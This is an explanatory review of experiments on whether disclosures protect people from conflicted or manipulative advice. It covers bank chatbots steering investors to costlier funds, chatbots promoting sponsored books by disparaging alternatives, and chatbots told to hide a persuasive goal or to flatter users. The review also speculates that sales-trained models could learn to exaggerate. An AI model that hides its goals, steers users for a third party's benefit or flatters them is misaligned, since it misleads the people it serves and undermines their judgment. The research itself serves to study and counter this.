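Investors learned about the bank's interest from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the bank's participant "receives a bonus payment, the size of which depends on your choice". They did not learn how large the bonus was or, more importantly, which fund triggered it. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to reply, if asked, that it had no information about the exact amount or structure of the bank's commission.

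Some investors may have missed or forgotten the sentence about the bonus. The comprehension questions before the task covered how contributions worked but not the bonus, and the paper reports no check of whether investors remembered it.

The bank version also combined two changes, naming a bank as the source of the advice and disclosing that the bank had an interest. Investors might have trusted a bank's chatbot more because banks know about funds, and less because this bank stood to gain. These reactions could have cancelled out. A version with a bank's chatbot and no mention of a bonus would separate the two effects.

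Even an investor who took the disclosure seriously had little to work with. Without knowing which fund paid the bank, the obvious response was to rely less on the chatbot whatever it recommended. If a chatbot promotes the better fund half the time, the rates for the bank's chatbot average out at

(90.0% + 35.2%) ÷ 2 = 62.6%.

Investors without advice chose the better fund 63.7% of the time. A warning that made everyone ignore the chatbot would therefore have improved the overall result by only about one percentage point. It would have prevented the harm from wrong advice but also removed nearly all the benefit from right advice.

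### Whether naming the fund would help

A directional disclosure identifies the choice the adviser profits from, for example "the bank earns a bonus if you choose provider B". In this experiment, that sentence alone would not have revealed which advice was wrong, because the chatbot always promoted the fund that paid the bank, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The disclosure might still have prompted investors to check the fees, which takes two subtractions and two multiplications.

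Disclosure could be more useful with real advisers who sometimes recommend a product that earns them less. In an invented example, a bank has 100 customers and earns a bonus only on provider B. Provider B is better for 50 of them, and provider A is better for the rest. The bank's chatbot recommends B to all 50 customers who would do better with it, and to 30 of those who would do better with A.

| Recommendation | Customers | Right | Wrong |
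|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 30 |

A customer who knows that the bank profits from option B can accept a recommendation of option A straight away and be suspicious only when it recommends B. If the customer knows only that the bank has some interest in the choice, they have no reason to treat the two recommendations differently.

How much the directional disclosure helps depends on what suspicious customers do when the chatbot recommends B. If they choose for themselves, and do as well as the unadvised investors, about 51 of those 80 will choose the better fund. Together with the 20 who accept A, that makes 71 good choices out of 100, which is more than the 64 from ignoring every recommendation but barely more than the 70 from following every one. If customers instead work out the fees whenever the chatbot recommends B, they could all choose correctly.

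### Labels on sponsored books

In a shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) did tell people which products the chatbot was promoting. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose one in five of the books participants saw to be "sponsored".

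In the disclosed version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted book. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books afterwards.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
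| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Adding a warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.47 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have had a moderate effect. Even a fall of 15.2 points would have left 46% of participants choosing a sponsored book, far more than with the neutral chatbot. The researchers collected the data for the labelled version about two weeks after those for the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less secure.

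Detection roughly doubled with the labels but was still low for something printed on the screen. Part of the reason may be how the researchers measured it. They first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering, and gave a zero to anyone who said no. Everyone else's score was the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored. A participant who read every label but answered no, because they did not regard openly labelled promotion as bias, would therefore also have received a zero.

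The conversations suggest that labels might not be enough, because the chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by underselling the others, and readers can't tell that from a label on the sponsored book. In the version without disclosure, the chatbots added caveats or discouraging remarks to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. They also more often described the other books in a flat, minimal way. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether people chose a sponsored book. This evidence is correlational, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

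The chatbots used almost the same tactics with the labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

A notice can describe what the chatbot is trying to do, rather than just identify products as a label does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that such a notice reduced persuasion on policy issues.

### Steering is not the same as error

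No book in the experiment was a wrong choice. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a reader as any other, and someone who saw the label and still wanted the book made no mistake. The experiment therefore measures how far a chatbot can steer people, but it cannot show whether they relied on it too much or whether the labels helped them tell good recommendations from bad.

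Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three versions with a persuasive chatbot, including the one with labels. If people had already learned everything that mattered to them from the labels, the later explanation should have changed fewer minds in that version. Still, most people who had kept their book kept it again, so few seem to have felt badly misled.

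Participants in the index fund experiment, which had a right answer, were not told which choice paid the adviser. The book experiment identified the promoted products but had no right answer. Earlier research on human advisers used tasks with a right answer and also told participants which answers would benefit the adviser.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more if their estimate was accurate. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Estimators read a note under some of the second group's suggestions,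 in large, bold type, that the adviser's pay depended on how high their estimate was.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results for 147 students. The true average value of the jars was $18.16.

| Adviser's pay | Suggestion | Estimate | Size of error | Estimator's pay per jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
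| For high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest raised their suggestions by an average of $4.00 when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the suggestions more, but their estimates were still $1.33 higher than without disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimators' errors were significantly larger. Their pay was 21% lower, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

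The jars are an awkward test because people tended to underestimate the value of the coins. Exaggerated advice therefore pushed the average estimate towards the true value, and with disclosure the average was only two cents off. Individual errors still grew, apparently because the estimates were more scattered.

Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task at which they were more accurate. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand to make it hard to miss. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while the houses had sold for about $190,000. With disclosure, estimators again discounted the advice more, but not enough, and their pay fell from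 $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a significant loss.

The direction of the adviser's interest was clear in both experiments, but estimators still adjusted too little. Cain also reports a direct comparison of directional and vague warnings, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, or an artificially low one. Others read only that the source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. With so few students per warning, the test could have missed a modest benefit from naming the direction, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

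Disclosure does not backfire in every experiment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm in some studies. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real conflicts of interest are often less obvious, and an adviser may sincerely believe in the product that pays best.

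### Which of these effects could apply to an AI

One problem Cain and colleagues describe is that people who receive the advice do not discount it enough. They have to guess how strongly the conflict has affected the adviser, and then ignore something they have already heard. Research on "anchoring" shows how hard it is to ignore information, because a number can influence people's estimates even when they know it is random. This problem does not depend on the adviser being human, so it should apply to an AI as well. The index fund and book experiments are consistent with that expectation.

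The other problems concern the adviser. In strategic exaggeration, advisers expect people to discount what they hear, so they push harder to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on this. An AI could come to do something similar without any feelings about its commission. If a company trained a chatbot to maximise sales, and disclosure labels made customers wary, training would favour wording that overcame their wariness.

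Chatbots that simply follow instructions have shown little sign of this so far. In the book experiment, the labels did not noticeably strengthen the models' tactics, apart from occasional praise of sponsorship. Neither experiment trained a model on its sales, so neither could show whether exaggeration develops over time.

Moral licensing is the feeling that misleading people is more acceptable once they have been warned. It assumes that the adviser would otherwise feel guilty, which is doubtful for a chatbot but could easily be true of the people who write its instructions. A company that has added a "Sponsored" label might feel freer to tell its chatbot to promote products aggressively, and that instruction would affect every conversation. The AI experiments could not detect this because the researchers wrote the instructions and gave the chatbot the same promotional goal with and without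 disclosure.

Cain's dissertation suggests that disclosure may also put pressure on the listener. A patient who learns that a doctor will benefit from a treatment may find it awkward to refuse, because refusing would seem to deny the doctor that benefit. This pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, which the user can close without embarrassment. But users might still feel it if they think of the person behind the chatbot, as investors could in the index fund experiment, where another participant stood to gain. Greubel and colleagues did not measure whether investors felt such pressure.

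### Checking the advice instead of warning about it

Greubel and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely mainly on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Financial law is stricter. European firms that give investment advice must act in the client's best interests, whether the adviser is a person or a program. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending a more expensive product is not in an ordinary investor's best interest if everything else is equal.

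The researchers propose that firms also screen their chatbots' recommendations. If two available products offer the same benefits and one leaves the customer with less money in every possible outcome, the chatbot should not recommend it unless the firm can document a reason specific to that customer. This screen would have caught every piece of wrong advice in their experiment without investors having to notice anything. It would not help people choose a novel, and it would rarely settle a choice between funds that track different indexes.

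They also suggest auditing chatbots that receive unusually low ratings. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference was significant but small, and most people who received the wrong advice followed it. Auditors might detect a problem from such ratings across thousands of conversations, but this would not protect the customers who gave them.

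Users can also ask for information in a form that leaves less room for persuasion. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table countered sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. For the index funds, a useful table would show how much the investor would have left with each provider after both fees, based on the amount they contribute. The investor could then identify the better fund without knowing who pays the adviser.

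## Disclosing that a chatbot persuades or flatters

A chatbot can mislead people even if nobody earns a commission from its advice. A political campaign might instruct it to argue for one side, or a model trained to please users might flatter them and agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

Two preregistered experiments in 2026 tested whether people resist a chatbot that persuades or flatters when a notice describes how it behaves. In one experiment, the notice halved the chatbot's effect on people's opinions. In the other, notices lowered trust in the chatbot but did not detectably change how people judged their own behaviour.

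### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Participants rated the policy on three sliders from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

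The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice a participant had seen. There were three versions:

- One group saw a plain chat window.
- Another group first saw a card with an "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to "an AI chatbot, not a person". A banner repeated the label during the chat.
- The remaining group saw the same card with more information. It included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its goal. The card also quoted part of the chatbot's actual instructions.

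Participants who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

| Disclosure | Average rise in support for the policy | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, position, method and hidden goal | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The full disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), after adjustment for people's starting attitudes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average, so it could hide a few exceptions.

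About 79% of the full-disclosure group remembered the extra information afterwards, and 1.4% of the label group wrongly remembered seeing it. If the disclosure only affected people who remembered it, its effect on them can be estimated by dividing the average difference between these two groups by the difference in recall:

6.66 ÷ (0.791 − 0.014) = 8.6 points.

The assumption is debatable, since a warning could make someone sceptical during the chat and then slip their mind.

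### Testing whether the AI label made no difference

Opinions changed about as much in the label group as in the group with no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect of the label large enough to matter.

Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a difference of 3.7 points in either direction would matter. They then tested whether the label reduced persuasion by at least that much, and whether it increased persuasion by at least that much. If the data rule out both, the true effect must be smaller than 3.7 points.

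The estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. Dividing its distance from each limit by the standard error gives

(0.06 + 3.7) ÷ 1.23 = 3.06 and (3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23 = 2.96.

Both results are well above 1.65, the value needed to reject a possibility at the usual 5% level. The 90% confidence interval supports the same conclusion, since it runs from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely within the limits. The label may have changed persuasion by a point or two, but it did not come close to halving it.

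The most likely reason is that the label told people something they already knew. In the group without a label, 98% correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that had not been there. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they had not simply overlooked it.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Friestad and Wright's (1994) persuasion knowledge model could explain why the fuller disclosure worked. According to this model, people use what they know about how others try to influence them to resist the attempts they recognise. A notice should therefore help if it reveals an intention they had not noticed, and add little if the intention is already obvious. Telling people that an adviser is an AI does not reveal what its advice is meant to achieve.

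Participants' answers fit this account. On scales from 1 to 7, people who saw the full disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than the label group on awareness of the chatbot's attempt to persuade them. They also argued against it more in their heads (by 0.49 points) and found it more manipulative (by 0.62 points), but they were not significantly angrier. The researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the answers cannot prove that recognising the attempt caused the resistance.

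The experiment also cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered, because people learned the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal together, a limitation Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. The hidden goal could have been especially damaging because it suggests dishonesty, and so a lack of integrity, even if every argument is sound.

### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

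The other experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), involved 2,610 people who had experienced a conflict over their own conduct, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Participants discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

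One group saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

| Banner | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI | "This chatbot is AI, not human." |
| Sycophancy | A statement that the chatbot is AI, then "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." |
| Sycophancy and harm | The sycophancy banner, plus a sentence about "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being" |

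Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and rated how willing they were to repair the conflict, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The next table shows how each banner changed the average answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Where the paper gives them, 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Measure | AI | Sycophancy | Sycophancy and harm |
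|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

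The warnings about sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average person to about the 43rd percentile of the group without a warning. People who saw these warnings also rated the chatbot as less objective. None of the warnings significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

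The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The AI banner and the longest banner met this standard for willingness to repair, but the shorter sycophancy warning did not. No banner clearly met it for participants' belief that they had been right. The warnings may therefore have had a small benefit that the experiment could not confirm.

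Even if the sycophancy warnings had a small benefit, it would be smaller than the one the UK researchers found. Their full disclosure reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations (confidence interval roughly 0.16 to 0.34). The most favourable values for the sycophancy warnings, 0.17 for repair and 0.20 for feeling right, are near the bottom of that range. The scales are not directly comparable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

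### Specific and general warnings

The UK participants learned exactly what their chatbot would argue, while the sycophancy banners described what the chatbot "may" do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because of the "third-person effect", in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

However, a general warning can work, as Orchinik and Rand found when they roughly halved a chatbot's effect on Americans' political attitudes.

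In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.50 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). Both estimates were imprecise, so naming the side might still help somewhat. But the large difference between the UK experiment and the conflict experiment probably isn't due only to how specific the warnings were.

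Even the general American warning described a purpose, telling people that someone could prompt the model to persuade or manipulate them. The sycophancy banners described a tendency to agree, without mentioning that anyone had instructed the chatbot to do so. Neither paper tests whether this difference matters, but the persuasion knowledge model suggests it might, because people may see a tendency as a fault rather than as an attempt to influence them.

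The warnings also differed in placement. In both the UK and American experiments, people read the warning before the conversation. In the conflict experiment, it appeared only as a banner above the chat, where people typing about a painful argument could easily ignore it. Some people did take it in, since trust ratings were lower. To find out whether placement matters, researchers would need to show the sycophancy warning on a card before the chat.

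### Arguments about policy and judgments of oneself

Ibrahim and colleagues think that sycophancy may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns people's view of themselves. They cite research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. In their own experiment, the warnings did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for. If sycophancy influences people through these feelings, a warning that only changes their opinion of the chatbot would leave most of that influence intact. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the feelings caused people's judgments.

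The researchers also suggest that a warning could make people wrongly feel that they understand the system. They cite work in which this feeling made people rely more on AI advice.

The personal subject is probably not the whole explanation, because warnings about sycophancy have failed in politics, where warnings about persuasion have worked. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

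Another possible reason, which neither paper proposes, is the direction in which the chatbot pushed people. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's view, except when that view was close to neutral, so a participant who distrusted it could return to their earlier opinion. A flattering chatbot mostly supports what people already believe, so those who distrust it and return to their earlier opinion may still think they were right.

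### What a warning cannot supply

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models sycophancy mathematically as a bias in the evidence people see, rather than as the addition of false claims. A sycophantic AI picks examples that would be likely if the user's belief were true, instead of examples that reflect how things are. A user who treats these examples as a fair sample can become very confident on little evidence.

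An invented conflict shows how this works. Suppose Ana thinks it is equally likely that she was right or wrong in an argument with a friend. An impartial adviser would make a supportive comment 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong. After three independent supportive comments, the odds that she was right are

1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.20)³ = 64 to 1.

But a chatbot that always sides with her makes supportive comments whether she was right or wrong. The probability is 100% in both cases, so three comments leave the odds at

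1 × (1.00 ÷ 1.00)³ = 1 to 1.

If Ana understands a warning about sycophancy, she should ignore the chatbot's comments and go back to thinking the odds that she was right are even. But she doesn't learn from the warning how the friend saw the argument. If she had been 90% sure she was right before the chat, ignoring the chatbot would leave her 90% sure.

The measured outcomes are also hard to compare. The UK researchers recorded attitudes before and after the chat, so they could calculate how much of the chatbot's influence the disclosure removed. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's judgments of the conflict only after the chat, and every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot. Earlier research had found that such a chatbot makes people less willing to repair conflicts, but this experiment did not measure the size of that effect. If the chatbot had only a small effect on these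 participants, even a warning that removed most of it would have changed their judgments only slightly.

Ordinary sycophancy may influence decisions less than people fear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investment choices and questions with a right answer. Participants said which way they leaned before some of them talked to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet the chats moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on the tasks with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations.

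One explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the difference rose to 59 points and people's choices converged less, but they still did not move further apart than the choices of people who had no chat. A warning about ordinary sycophancy might therefore add little, much like a label identifying a chatbot as an AI.

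This explanation only partly fits the conflict experiment, because the chatbot there was told to take the user's side and was probably more one-sided than people were used to. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people don't discount flattery enough in such cases, so a warning should have been more useful. But the tasks in their study did not ask people to admit that they had treated someone badly.

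If the problem is missing evidence, teaching people to ask for it may help more. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI. Some received training in prompting an AI without encouraging sycophancy. The training improved the advice, because the AI copied fewer of the users' wrong rankings, but it did not stop errors from spreading through the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model itself, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side.

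### Less influence and better judgment

Neither experiment scored the chatbot's advice as right or wrong case by case, so neither can show whether disclosure made people better at judging advice. The UK experiment counted people as resisting persuasion whether the argument they ignored was good or bad.

People who saw the disclosure probably ignored some good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used language models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and check them against web sources. The models rated 95.7% of the claims as accurate, with little difference between groups. The disclosure therefore mostly reduced the effect of accurate information.

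Some of this caution may still have been justified. Suppose there are five strong facts in favour of a policy and five against it. A chatbot that presents only the five in favour makes no false claims, but a listener who gives them full weight will judge the policy too favourably. People who know the chatbot's instructions have good reason to expect a one-sided selection, but they can't tell how much to discount the argument because they don't know what the chatbot has left out.

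Recognising manipulation is also a different skill from recognising falsehood. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 participants in which training people to spot emotional manipulation made them better at spotting it, but improved their ability to tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. But the review also cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which preparing people for manipulation improved their judgment without making them distrust everything. Most of this research used fixed messages such as social media posts, so it may not apply to conversations.

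The lower trust in the conflict experiment was probably a move in the right direction. The chatbot would have sided with users whoever was at fault, so its support was no evidence that they had behaved well, and they should have trusted its verdict very little. But the researchers did not compare trust with a measure of trustworthiness, so they cannot show how close participants came to an appropriate level of trust. Some participants may also have been in the right, so an apology may not always have been an improvement.

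Researchers could test judgment directly by having a chatbot argue for correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, then checking whether a disclosure helps people tell which answers are correct. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can protect people from manipulation while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

### What European law requires of chatbots

European law now requires the kind of notice that had no detectable effect in either experiment. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is, roughly, a company or public body that offers the system under its own name. The notice must be clear and given no later than a person's first interaction with the system.

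There are two exceptions. Providers do not need a notice if someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious in the circumstances that they are dealing with an AI. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt.

The duty has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Some companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate rule requiring machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, but this extension did not cover the chatbot notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

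The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the required notice should help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust, as well as keep them from mistaking a chatbot for a person. Yet the notice only has to tell people that they are not dealing with a human, as in the Commission's sample wording, "You are interacting with an AI system". The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases, but expects reminders in riskier ones, such as financial and health advice or AI companions.

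The two experiments provide little evidence that such a notice calibrates trust when people already know they are using a chatbot. The UK label was more prominent than the law requires, but its effect on opinions was close to zero. The "not human" banner in the conflict experiment did not detectably change people's trust in the chatbot, their view of their own behaviour or their willingness to repair the conflict.

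A label could still be useful when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a person, for example on the phone. Neither experiment tested this. People also have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their opinion. But even a label that tells people something they didn't know may not reduce persuasion much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment in which a conversation was about as persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

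Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose whom they are acting for. A campaign's agent that did this would reveal its sponsor, but not its instructions to change people's minds or to hide that goal. The law on AI labels leaves other duties in place, including the ban on misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics.

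Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions as well as its identity. They point to the European rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how any personal data was used to target people. Campaigns may be reluctant to disclose this much voluntarily, because people in the UK experiment who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign could also describe its instructions falsely, so the researchers argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.
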